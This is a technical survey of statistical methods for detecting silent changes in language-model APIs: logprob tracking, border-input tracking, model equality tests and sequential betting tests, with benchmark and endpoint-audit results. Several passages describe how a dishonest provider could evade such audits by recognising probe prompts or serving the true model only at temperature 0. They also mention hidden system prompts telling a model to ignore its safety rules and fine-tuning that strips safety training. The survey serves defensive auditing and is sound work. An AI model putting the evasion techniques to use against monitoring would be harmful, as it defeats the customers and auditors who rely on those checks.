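To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered versions of a model. Ten come from full fine-tuning and ten from LoRA, with between 1 and 512 training steps and one conversation per step. The conversations were real exchanges with GPT-4, which resemble what a chat model already produces, so the resulting changes are hard to detect. Another 22 versions have weights set to zero, from about one in a thousand up to all of them, starting either with the smallest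 weights or at random. The last 16 have random noise added to every weight.

The benchmark was applied to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, which gave 290 altered versions. The probes were mixed with unrelated requests to produce realistic noise. Each altered version was tested 1,000 times against its original, and each original was tested 1,000 times against itself.

The paper compares logprob tracking with two methods that use only the model's text output. The first gives the model 100 multiple-choice algebra questions from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, and compares the share of correct answers to each question. The second, model equality testing, compares the distributions of longer answers to 25 prompts.

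| Method | ROC AUC (95% confidence interval) | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| MMLU algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The confidence intervals for the first two methods overlap heavily, so the overall scores alone are weak evidence that logprob tracking is more accurate than the algebra questions. The two methods clearly differ in cost, by a factor of more than 2,000.

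The $0.14 a year pays for one request an hour at GPT-4.1's prices, so gathering ten new responses takes ten hours. An evaluator who sent 20 requests every hour would pay about $2.84 a year. The costs of the other two methods are also based on one sample per prompt each hour, so the ratios between the three costs would stay the same if every method sampled 20 times as often.

The overall scores also average over changes that any method would catch, such as deleting every weight, and changes that almost no method can. The smallest change that each method detects reliably, with an ROC AUC of at least 0.9, is more informative. Model equality testing needed half of the weights to be deleted, while testing with the algebra questions needed a sixteenth. Logprob tracking detected the deletion of one weight in 1,024, the smallest share in the benchmark. It also detected full fine-tuning after a single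 step on one conversation.

In their 2026 follow-up, Chauvin and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine models and added even smaller changes. Logprob tracking again detected fine-tuning very well, and a text-only method based on border inputs did almost as well.

The choice of prompt made little difference to detection. Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts with average lengths from 1.5 to 33 tokens, and the longest scored only about 0.01 higher in ROC AUC than the shortest. This supports the idea that a change affects the output on almost any prompt, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess which one will reveal it. The result applies only to changes like those in the benchmark, which all altered the weights without limiting the effect to particular inputs.

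All three methods were worst at detecting changes made with LoRA. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to the size of the updates. One step of full fine-tuning moved the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B by a total distance of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, while one LoRA step moved them by 4.3 × 10⁻⁹, about 3,000 times less. It took 256 LoRA steps to move the model about as far as one full step. The small matrices in an adapter can make only a limited range of corrections, so they capture only part of the update from full fine-tuning.

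The poor result may therefore reflect these particular adapters more than LoRA in general. Both kinds of training used the same very low learning rate, the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights. Developers usually train adapters at a much higher rate than for full fine-tuning. An adapter that noticeably changes a model's behavior should be easier to detect than most of those in TinyChange.

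### Monitoring 189 commercial endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers in 2025. They queried the endpoints hourly for more than four months, though they monitored each one for only about 12 weeks on average. Every hour they computed S between the latest 24 responses and the 24 before those.

The study counted a change only when S exceeded its own recent average by at least 12 standard deviations and also exceeded 1.0, a much stricter threshold than the permutation test would have set. A score of 1.0 means that the log probabilities moved by 1 on average, which corresponds to multiplying or dividing a token's probability by about 2.7. The change in the worked example had an S of 0.067, far too low to count. The strict rule protects against false alarms on noisy endpoints but gives up much of the sensitivity demonstrated in the benchmark, so the study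 probably missed many small changes.

Even so, it found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Two appeared on both the free and the paid version of the same model, so the number of separate events is slightly lower. All but three affected models with open weights. The rate was about 0.27 changes per endpoint per year for OpenAI, xAI and Azure, compared with about 1.1 for the other providers. It found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

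Published weights therefore don't guarantee a stable service. A closed model's service can also change when a second company hosts it. Azure's GPT-4o endpoint showed one change between June and December 2025, while OpenAI's own endpoint for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o showed none.

No provider has confirmed any of the 37 changes. Chauvin and colleagues wrote to four companies about the earlier ones. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Chance is unlikely to explain shifts this large and persistent, but without confirmation nobody can calculate how many were false alarms or how many real changes the monitor missed.

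### Where the method does not work

The main obstacle is access to log probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable OpenRouter endpoints returned. Some of the most widely used models don't provide them. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a documentation page on using OpenAI's software with Claude, lists both settings that request log probabilities as "ignored". In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", although GPT-5.1 still returned some.

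Providers have a reason to withhold token probabilities, because researchers have used them to reconstruct hidden prompts and infer parts of a model's internal design. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin asks providers to return them at least for open-weight models and models behind the frontier, where theft is not a threat.

A provider can also make the method more expensive by requiring longer outputs. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. At the benchmark's prices, the minimum raises the cost of hourly sampling from $0.14 to about $1.72 a year, which is still cheap.

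Deliberate evasion is a more serious problem. A provider could recognize the letter "x" and answer it with the old model or with stored log probabilities. Almost any prompt works, so an evaluator can use several less conspicuous ones, but has to collect reference responses for each before the model changes.

Some changes don't affect the first output token. A provider that wants shorter answers during busy hours could raise the probability of the token that ends a response, and the first token after "x" might stay the same. Chauvin and colleagues consider such changes rare. The method also misses changes limited to certain requests, like the covert limits on Claude Fable 5.

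The test does not identify the cause of a change it reports. One alarm on the provider Chutes came from an endpoint where the names of the tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text. Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any systematic difference because it can affect the reproducibility of research, and they recommend using the method as a cheap first alarm that prompts a closer investigation. The size of S does not reliably indicate how urgent that investigation is, because S measures how far the probabilities after "x" have moved, and a harmless software update can move them further than a few steps of harmful fine-tuning.

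## Detecting any change from output text alone

Most endpoints on OpenRouter return no log probabilities, so an evaluator usually has to work from sampled tokens alone. Detecting a change by comparing ordinary answers takes hundreds of queries. With well-chosen inputs and a temperature of 0, about 15 one-token answers are often enough.

### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the task as a two-sample test, a standard problem in statistics. The evaluator collects one set of answers from the reference and another from the candidate, using the same prompts and temperature, and tests whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. The reference can be a copy of the published weights or the same API at an earlier date.

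Counting exact repeats would not work, because two answers of 50 tokens rarely match even when they come from the same model. Gao and colleagues instead measure how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which both have the same token. This count, *k*, is the counterpart of the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two sequences differ. From it they compute the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

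MMD = (average k within the reference set) + (average k within the candidate set) − 2 × (average k between the sets)

If the model has not changed, answers are about as similar between the sets as within them, and the MMD is close to zero. Suppose the reference gives "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the candidate gives "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". Within each set, the two answers agree at two positions. Between the sets, two of the four pairs agree at one position and the other two at none, for an average of 0.5. The MMD is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. As in logprob tracking, the evaluator can shuffle the answers between the sets many times to find out how large a value chance alone produces.

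The main experiments used 25 prompts, each an instruction to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, with answers of up to 50 tokens sampled at a temperature of 1. The test had a median power of 77.4% at a false alarm rate of 5%, using an average of ten answers per prompt, or 250 from each version. The changes included quantization and a watermark, a statistical pattern that a provider adds to text to recognize it later. Power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, which Gao and colleagues consider an acceptable way to serve a model.

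The same Wikipedia prompts revealed fine-tuning on computer code, with more than 50% power after one pass through 1,000 examples. Full fine-tuning therefore changes answers on unrelated subjects enough to show in the text as well as in the log probabilities.

Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of the published weights, and 11 endpoints did. Every Perplexity endpoint failed. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and adds that the company saw none of the work before publication.)

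A failed test does not mean customers got worse answers. On programming problems, the MMD between two versions explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed.

Each audit cost less than a dollar, but running one every hour would take about 2.2 million answers a year. Later work has tried to get more information from each query by using a trusted copy of the model or choosing better inputs.

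### Using a trusted copy of the model

When a model's weights are public, an evaluator can generate the reference answers locally, and only the answers from the API count against the query budget.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether an API serves the same model as a local copy. The test sends each of 100 ordinary user prompts to the API once and generates 100 answers to each prompt locally. It then uses the local copy to score every answer. A token has rank 1 if it was the copy's first choice, rank 2 if it was the second, and so on, and an answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. If the API serves the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the 100 local ones, so about 10 of the 100 API answers should land in the highest-scoring tenth for their prompt. If 30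 do, the API is probably serving something else. The actual test checks for unevenness across the whole range at once.

The prompts look like normal traffic, so a provider can't easily recognize an audit and answer it with the right model. A provider could still answer only some requests with a cheaper model. Zhu and colleagues simulated this and averaged the test's power over every share of substituted requests from 0% to 100%. A test that could not detect the change at all would score 0.05, its false alarm rate.

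| Change | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B quantized to 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B quantized to 4 bits | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma-2-9B quantized to 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B quantized to 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B quantized to 8 bits | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Both tests used 100 API answers, and neither could reliably detect 8-bit quantization of Gemma or Mistral. Hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules were much easier to detect, and the rank-based test scored between 0.86 and 0.90 on them.

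The same study found a weakness in comparing text position by position. The MMD test flagged one Mistral endpoint in every trial, while the rank-based test flagged it in 19% of them. The API omitted the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. After Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the MMD test flagged the endpoint in 21% of trials.

A trusted copy can also check an answer token by token, which is the approach of *DiFR*. Many systems sample by adding a random number to each logit and choosing the token with the highest total. If the provider and the evaluator start their random number generators from the same seed, they add the same random numbers. An honest provider's tokens then match the local copy's choices more than 98% of the time. Where the tokens differ, the evaluator measures by how much the provider's token lost:

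gap = (z_c + T × g_c) − (z_p + T × g_p)

Here z is a token's logit in the local copy, g is that token's random number and T is the temperature. The letter c marks the copy's choice, and p marks the provider's. Rounding errors produce a few small gaps, and a different model produces more and larger ones.

The average gap over 300 output tokens distinguished models quantized to 4 bits from unmodified ones with an ROC AUC above 0.999. One long answer contains that many tokens, but the experiment drew them from many answers. Detecting subtler changes, such as storing the model's intermediate results in 8 bits, took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens.

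The provider has to accept a seed and use a known sampling procedure, unless the temperature is 0. In November 2025, *DiFR* used temperature 0 to audit five providers of Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's output was close to the reference output, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Output from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra was further from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older version of the text that wraps each user message, including an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. A dishonest provider could pass the audit by running the right model only for requests at temperature 0.

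Harmless differences like the older wrapper are common. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether an endpoint falls outside the whole range of legitimate ways to serve a model. The audit met its target for false alarms on all 26 honest endpoints tested. With a few hundred requests, it also detected a provider that sent 10% of its traffic to another model.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of requests needed to detect partial substitution. If a provider diverts a share ε of requests, and each diverted answer gives the substitution away with probability q, the number of queries that leaves a probability δ of missing it is

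n = ln(1/δ) / (ε × q)

For ε = 10%, q = 20% and δ = 5%, the formula gives 150 queries. It is nearly the same as the formula for seeing a rare behavior at least once, with ε × q as the share of revealing answers. For quantized models, q varied with both the prompt and the model.

### Why a tie between tokens is so sensitive

A customer who monitors a closed model has no trusted copy. Chauvin and colleagues developed Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT) for this case. It uses border inputs, on which two or more tokens are nearly tied as the model's first choice. The earlier example, in which "yes" had a logit of 2.0 and "no" had 1.9, was nearly a border input.

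Suppose a small change in the weights raises or lowers the logit of each token *i* by *d_i*, and let *p_i* be the token's probability at temperature *T*. How easily sampled tokens reveal the change depends on a signal-to-noise ratio. Written out for individual tokens, it is

SNR² = (1/T²) × [ Σ_i p_i d_i² − (Σ_i p_i d_i)² ]

The expression in square brackets is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the token probabilities. It is zero if every logit rises by the same amount, because that leaves the probabilities unchanged. For small changes, the best possible test with a false alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80% needs about 6.2 / SNR² answers if the evaluator knows both distributions.

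If only two tokens have a real chance of appearing, with probabilities p and 1 − p, the formula becomes

SNR² = p(1 − p) × (d₁ − d₂)² / T²

Lowering the temperature T raises 1/T², which makes the change easier to detect. But if one token is even slightly more likely than the other, a lower temperature also concentrates the probability on that token, and p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially. It eventually shrinks faster than 1/T² grows, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls to zero as the temperature does. If the two tokens are exactly tied, each keeps a probability of one half at any temperature, so p(1 − p) stays at 1/4 and the ratio grows without limit.

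The following table applies the formula to a change that moves the difference between the two logits by 0.01:

| Temperature | Answers needed if the tokens are tied | Answers needed if one leads by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 247,000 | 263,000 |
| 0.1 | 2,500 | 93,000 |
| 0.05 | 620 | 3.4 million |
| 0.02 | 100 | 1.8 trillion |

The tie hardly matters at a temperature of 1, but at 0.02 the test is easy with a tie and impossible without one. An evaluator who lowers the temperature without choosing inputs that have a tie may therefore make detection harder.

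Chauvin and colleagues found many inputs on which a model's first token varied at temperature 0, even though logits are continuous and exact ties between the top logits should in theory almost never occur. They attribute this to limited numerical precision, which can round two logits to the same value, and to noise in the server's arithmetic, which can change the winner of a near tie from one request to the next. B3IT relies on this noise to reveal the ties, while logprob tracking has to average it out.

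### Finding border inputs and testing with them

Nobody needs to know anything about the model's internals to find border inputs. (Other methods do construct sensitive inputs from the weights.) The procedure has three steps:

1. Send very short prompts, ideally a single token each, at temperature 0 and ask for one token in reply. Try each prompt up to three times, and keep it if it produces two different tokens. Stop after finding five such prompts.
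2. Send each of the five prompts 50 times and save the answers as the reference.
3. To check for a change later, send each prompt three times and compare the new tokens with the saved ones.

The limit of three tries per prompt comes from a short calculation. If a share *f* of prompts produce a fair two-way tie, finding one border input takes 4/f requests on average with at most two tries per prompt, and 4/f − 2/3 with at most three. When 1% of prompts are ties, those averages are 400 and 399.3. Allowing a fourth try raises the average to about 456, because most of the extra requests go to prompts that always give the same token. Three is the best limit unless more than three quarters of the prompts are ties, though it is only slightly better than two.

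In tests on nine open models, 20,000 prompts per model yielded 105 to 1,182 border inputs. At those rates, finding five of them takes about 250 to 2,900 requests.

The simplest comparison reports a change whenever a token appears in one set of answers and not in the other. For a fair tie between *k* tokens, with n₁ reference answers and n₂ new ones, the false alarm rate is at most

k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

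With two tokens, 50 reference answers and three new ones, this comes to 25%, nearly all of it from the new answers. If the model has not changed, three draws from a fair two-way tie are identical with probability 2 × (1/2)³, or 1/4. Three identical answers to one border input are therefore weak evidence of a change.

Applying this rule to each of five inputs makes the problem worse. If the inputs behave independently, at least one of them gives three identical answers in 76% of tests, but all five do so in only one test in 1,024 (4⁵). Chauvin and colleagues therefore combined the inputs into a single score. For each input, they computed the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' shares in the two sets, and then averaged it over the five inputs.

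Suppose the saved answers to one input are half "yes" and half "no". Two new answers of "yes" and one of "no" give a distance of ½ × (|0.667 − 0.5| + |0.333 − 0.5|), or 0.17. Three answers of "yes" give 0.5, and three answers of a token that never appeared before give 1. With five such inputs and an unchanged model, the average behaves as follows:

| Inputs with three identical answers | Average distance | Chance of at least this many |
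|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.43 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 0.37 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 37% |
| 1 | 0.23 | 76% |

A change that breaks all five ties always gives an average distance of at least 0.5. An evaluator who reports a change when the average distance is 0.5 or more has a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Lowering the threshold to 0.43 also catches changes that break only four ties, but raises the false alarm rate to 1.6%.

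An hourly monitor with a false-alarm rate of just 0.1% would still raise about nine false alarms a year. Repeating the test after each alarm solves this with few extra tests, since two false alarms in a row would occur about once in a million pairs of tests. Sampling more answers per input also helps, because ten draws from two equally likely answers are all identical only once in 512 times.

These probabilities depend on the draws being independent, which Chauvin and colleagues assume to make the mathematics tractable. As with logprob tracking, probes sent close together may share rounding errors. An unchanged model could then give identical answers to all five inputs, so the evaluator should spread the requests over time.

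### Results on deliberately altered models

On the extended TinyChange benchmark, B3IT reached an average ROC AUC of 0.9 using five inputs with three answers each. Sending these 15 one-token requests every hour would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Model equality testing at temperature 0, the next-best method that uses only text, reached 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88, hence the claim that B3IT is about 30 times cheaper.

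The method was also sensitive to very small amounts of training. After a single step of fine-tuning on one example, its ROC AUC was still 0.87, so an altered model would score lower than an unaltered one only about 13% of the time.

With a budget of 50 requests, sampling five inputs ten times each worked better than sampling one input 50 times. A likely reason is that a change may move the logits of an input's two tied tokens by nearly the same amount, so repeating that input reveals little. Another input has a different pair of tied tokens, whose logits may move by different amounts.

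One of the nine models, OLMo-2-7B, began every answer with the same token, so no input could produce a tie for the first token. Chauvin and colleagues therefore requested two tokens from this model and used the second.

### Results on commercial endpoints

The larger of two field studies looked for border inputs on 131 endpoints, which covered 78 models from 34 providers. It used up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint and found at least one border input on 78% of the endpoints and at least five on 69%. The study favored cheap endpoints and excluded any with an average price above $0.50 per million tokens, so the 78% may not hold for the most expensive models.

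An earlier search on 93 endpoints included some well-known closed models. It found about 50 border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's API, but none for the same model on Amazon Bedrock in almost 15,000 requests. How a provider runs a model can therefore affect whether a usable input exists.

Of those 93 endpoints, 53 had at least one border input, and Chauvin and colleagues monitored those 53 for 23 days. They sent each input three times a day and counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. Eight endpoints met this condition.

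One of the eight was the replacement of Mistral-7B that Together AI confirmed. In a changelog entry from January 23, 2026, the company also reported redirecting DeepSeek-V3-0324 to DeepSeek-V3.1. The monitor detected changes to DeepSeek-V3-0324 at two other providers, Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. These may have been similar replacements, but no provider has confirmed them.

Any of the eight is unlikely to be due to chance, because five fair ties that had not changed would rarely reach 0.5 even on one day. But the only confirmed case is the replacement of a whole model, which many other tests would also have detected. The evidence that B3IT can detect very small changes comes from the benchmark. The four-day rule excluded short faults and any change near the beginning or end of the study.

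If the monitor had run every hour, it would have cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year. Finding the inputs and collecting the reference answers cost less than half a cent per endpoint.

### Where border inputs fail

B3IT looks for random differences at the start of a model's output, which for a reasoning model is the start of its chain of thought. If the API shows the reasoning, the evaluator can use its first word. Two of the 131 endpoints, both serving OpenAI's gpt-oss models on Amazon Bedrock, hid the reasoning completely, so the search could not begin. Log probabilities are often missing for reasoning models too, so an evaluator may be unable to use either of the two cheapest tests.

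On many endpoints, the answers at exactly temperature 0 differed from those at temperatures just above it. Chauvin and colleagues suspect that the provider's software follows separate, hard-coded rules for 0. If so, a test at 0 could miss a fault that affects only customers who use higher temperatures. Raising the temperature slightly avoids this problem and makes inputs with varying answers easier to find, but more of those inputs are poor ones, on which the top tokens are not nearly equal in probability.

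Testers might also need a slightly higher temperature if providers adopt software that removes noise from their arithmetic. A model that always rounds the same way gives the same token every time at temperature 0, even when two tokens are almost tied.

Border inputs rarely carry over from one model to another. A border input on one endpoint had 2.4 times higher odds than other inputs of also being one on another endpoint that served the same model, but only 1.07 times higher odds when the endpoints served different models. Border inputs are good detectors for this reason, since a tie that persisted after a change of model would not reveal the change. The evaluator therefore has to search each endpoint separately, and search again after every real change.

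## Testing whether a chosen behavior has shifted

When a developer updates a model on purpose, the change detectors in the last two sections will almost certainly detect a change, which the developer already expects. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026), a paper on certifying updates, points out that a useful update should change the model's decisions. The developer has a narrower question, such as whether a model retrained to write better code has also become more toxic.

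A behavioral shift test can check whether a chosen behavior has changed by more than a set tolerance. The evaluator has to choose the behavior, the tolerance, inputs that can bring the behavior out, and a scoring function that gives each answer a number, usually from 0 to 1. The scoring function can be a program, a person or another model.

### Betting that the scores differ

The sequential test by Richter and colleagues uses a technique called testing by betting. The evaluator gambles imaginary money against the claim that the behavior has not changed. If the claim is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, so a large profit is evidence against it. With no tolerance, the test works as follows:

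1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Choose a betting function φ, which turns any score into a number between −1/2 and 1/2.
3. Send the next input to both versions and score the answers. If the reference scores b and the candidate scores b′, multiply the wealth by 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′).
4. Report a change and stop if the wealth has reached 1/α, where α is the chosen false alarm rate. For a rate of 5%, the target is 20.
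5. Otherwise, use the scores so far to improve φ, and go back to step 3.

The limits on φ keep the multiplier above zero, so one bad bet can't reduce the wealth to zero. In Richter and colleagues' version, φ is a small neural network trained on all the earlier scores. It can learn to bet on any difference between the two sets of scores, including a wider spread with the same average.

Suppose the scoring function gives 1 to a toxic answer and 0 to any other. An evaluator who suspects that toxicity has risen could fix φ at 0.25 for a score of 0 and at −0.25 for a score of 1. The wealth then grows by half when only the candidate's answer is toxic, halves when only the reference's is, and otherwise stays the same. The table follows a made-up run and lists only the inputs on which the two scores differed:

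| Input | Toxic answer from | Wealth, no tolerance | Wealth, 5-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | candidate | 1.50 | 1.36 |
| 9 | candidate | 2.25 | 1.80 |
| 13 | candidate | 3.38 | 2.44 |
| 18 | reference | 1.69 | 1.08 |
| 22 | candidate | 2.53 | 1.46 |
| 25 | candidate | 3.80 | 2.03 |
| 31 | candidate | 5.70 | 2.62 |
| 36 | candidate | 8.54 | 3.47 |
| 40 | candidate | 12.81 | 4.71 |
| 44 | candidate | 19.22 | 6.40 |
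| 50 | candidate | 28.83 | 8.26 |

Without a tolerance, the evaluator reports a change at input 50. If the true rates are 5% in the reference and 20% in the candidate, and the two versions' answers are independent, these bets reach 20 after about 65 inputs on average, though an unlucky run can take much longer. The fixed-sample formula requires 76 answers per model, and a test of that size still misses the change one time in five.

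The example also assumes that the evaluator starts with a good φ. In practice, the first bets are weak because φ has been trained on little data. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) modifies the betting strategy to address this early phase, and the modified strategy had more power than previous strategies on a range of real and synthetic problems.

### Why the evaluator can look after every input

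Repeated checks raise the false alarm rate of an ordinary significance test, but the betting test's rate stays at or below α however often the evaluator checks. When the two versions are equally toxic, an input on which only the candidate is toxic is as likely as one on which only the reference is. The evaluator is therefore equally likely to gain or lose half their wealth, so their average wealth stays at 1.

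If many evaluators test an unchanged model and each stops on reaching a wealth of 20, their average wealth can't exceed 1, so at most one in 20 of them can ever reach 20. This result, known as Ville's inequality, holds however long they continue and however often they check the results. They can also change φ as often as they like, provided they choose each bet before seeing the scores it applies to.

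### Adding a tolerance

To allow a shift of size ε, Richter and colleagues divide each multiplier by exp(ε):

[1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)] / exp(ε)

Here ε is a limit on the distance between the two sets of scores. This distance is the highest average of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted φ could achieve. If the true distance is at most ε, the average multiplier is at most (1 + ε) / exp(ε), which is never more than 1, so the argument about the evaluators still holds.

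In the example, φ stays between −0.25 and 0.25, so a rise of 5 percentage points in toxic answers is a distance of 0.025. Dividing by exp(0.025) reduces the evaluator's wealth by about 2.5% at every input. In the last column of the table, the wealth at input 50 is only 8.26, so the test continues. Detecting a rise from 5% to 20% takes about 130 inputs on average, twice as many as before.

The division also makes the test stricter than its stated tolerance. With a reference rate of 5%, the candidate crosses the 5-point tolerance at 10%, but even the best bets don't make the wealth grow on average until the candidate's rate reaches about 14%. The test may never report a shift that falls in between. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, avoid this gap by subtracting the tolerance inside the bet. In its simplest form, their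 multiplier is

1 + λ(d − δ)

where d is the candidate's score minus the reference's, δ is the tolerated rise and λ is the size of the bet. For any true rise above δ, a small enough λ makes the wealth grow, although a rise barely above δ takes a great many inputs to detect.

A tolerance in percentage points is also easier to justify to a regulator than a distance between score distributions. Richter and colleagues set ε by measuring the distance that a harmless change produces, such as a different temperature. But for heavily altered models, their estimates of the distance were still rising even after they had used the entire dataset. So the value of ε depends partly on how much data the evaluator used to estimate it.

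### Results on toxicity and translation

For the main experiment, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open chat models (Llama3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-1.1-7b and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2) on 50,000 unsafe answers to remove their safety training. This produced ten corrupted checkpoints of each model. The inputs came from RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of text openings for a model to continue. Perspective API, an automatic scorer, estimated what share of readers would find each continuation toxic.

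Each checkpoint went through 48 test runs of up to 2,000 inputs, with the tolerance set to zero. The test detected a change in almost 80% of runs even for the Llama checkpoints closest to the original, and the more a checkpoint differed, the fewer inputs the test needed. Hundreds of inputs were often enough, but these models had lost their safety training, and the test sometimes missed the subtlest changes even with 2,000 inputs.

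When they compared each original model with itself, using up to 4,000 inputs, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. They also ran the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, an ordinary significance test, after every batch of 25 inputs. It gave false alarms in 2 of 24 runs each for Llama and Gemma, while the betting test gave one for Llama and none for Gemma. These are too few runs to establish a difference between the two methods, so the case for the betting test rests on the proof.

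A second experiment resembled a real audit more closely. Richter and colleagues trained Llama3 on five mixtures of unrelated tasks, and its toxicity rose in all five cases. The most toxic version was trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, and it was more toxic than a Llama3 model deliberately trained to refuse less. The test flagged all five versions in every run of up to 4,000 inputs when ε was set to 0.0038, the distance that a change of sampling settings produces.

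The detection rate fell at higher tolerances, as it should. For one model, the test raised an alarm in 3 of 24 runs at two settings where the estimated distance was within the tolerance. These alarms could be due to chance, or the estimated distance could be too low.

The translation test was designed to raise an alarm only if quality changed by more than it does when a few worked examples are added to the prompt. Such examples raised Llama3-8B's average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 0.168 to 0.177. Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, scored 0.297, and the test detected its difference from Llama3-8B in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 inputs.

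With larger models, by contrast, the test found no shift beyond the tolerance in ten runs of up to 600 inputs. Worked examples raised Llama3-70B's score from 0.079 to 0.121, and Aya-23-35B scored 0.123. Aya's score was more than 50% higher than Llama's score without examples, but adding examples raised Llama's score by almost as much, so the tolerance covered the difference.

### When people have to score the answers

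Perspective API can score thousands of answers cheaply. When experts have to score the answers instead, the labels cost far more than the queries. Two methods from 2026 need fewer labels and still let the evaluator stop at any time.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) introduces DISCERN, a method that compares the two versions' answers before labeling any of them. When the versions give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so only inputs on which they disagree can change the accuracy. If they disagree on 2% of inputs, accuracy can't have moved by more than 2 points. An evaluator with a tolerance of 3 points can then approve the update without labels, after checking enough unlabeled traffic to confirm the 2%. Otherwise, DISCERN requires labels for a sample of the disagreements.

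In Balachandran's tests, 56% of the harmless updates needed no labels. When labels were needed, DISCERN used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for labeling inputs at random. Most of these tests used small classifiers, and the language models only sorted film reviews by sentiment. The guarantee doesn't cover open-ended text that a judge grades. Two chatbots rarely word an answer identically, so they would count as disagreeing on almost every input.

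Large intended updates cause a similar difficulty, because the old and new versions disagree too often for the evaluator to approve the update without labels. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, the developer declares before training which kinds of input the update should affect. The evaluator then applies the label-free check only to the remaining inputs.

Zhou, Xie and Liu's method, SOLD, adds an AI judge that predicts, for every input, whether only the new version is right, only the old one is, or neither has an advantage. The evaluator then uses human labels on a few inputs to correct the judge's average prediction, and bets on the corrected estimate. The test ends with a decision that the update improved accuracy, worsened it, or left it within the tolerance.

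SOLD was tested on four updates of open models, such as Llama-3 to Llama-3.1, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. Labeling at random without a judge took 5.4 times as many labels as SOLD on average, and DISCERN took 6.7 times as many. No method made a wrong decision in 9,600 runs. In simulations where the two versions' answers differed on every input, as free text usually does, SOLD needed between 128 and 1,535 labels with a tolerance of 5 points.

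A standard design that mainly labels the inputs on which the judge is unsure took 9.5 times as many labels as SOLD on MMLU-Pro. The correction gives a large weight to an input that the evaluator rarely labels when they do label it, so a single confident mistake by the judge could reduce the evaluator's wealth to zero. The evaluator therefore has to keep every bet small, even if the judge never makes such a mistake. SOLD checks confident predictions often enough to allow larger bets.

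### Showing that a behavior has not shifted

If the wealth stays below 20, the behavior may still have shifted, since the evaluator may have stopped too early to detect it. To claim that a shift is within the tolerance, the evaluator has to rule out both a larger rise and a larger fall. SOLD does this by running a separate bet against each possibility, each with a target of 40 when the overall error rate is 5%.

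An evaluator with a fixed set of questions can instead report how large a shift could have gone unnoticed. Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. For the Qwen model trained on three-quarters harmful medical advice, this range was within 3 points of zero on self-interest. This bound applies only with reasoning on, because the shift was clear with reasoning off.

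Small tolerated losses add up over repeated updates. Ten updates that each lower accuracy by one point can all pass a test with a 2-point tolerance and leave the model 10 points worse. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) suggests comparing every release with one fixed reference, or keeping a running total of the tolerance already used.

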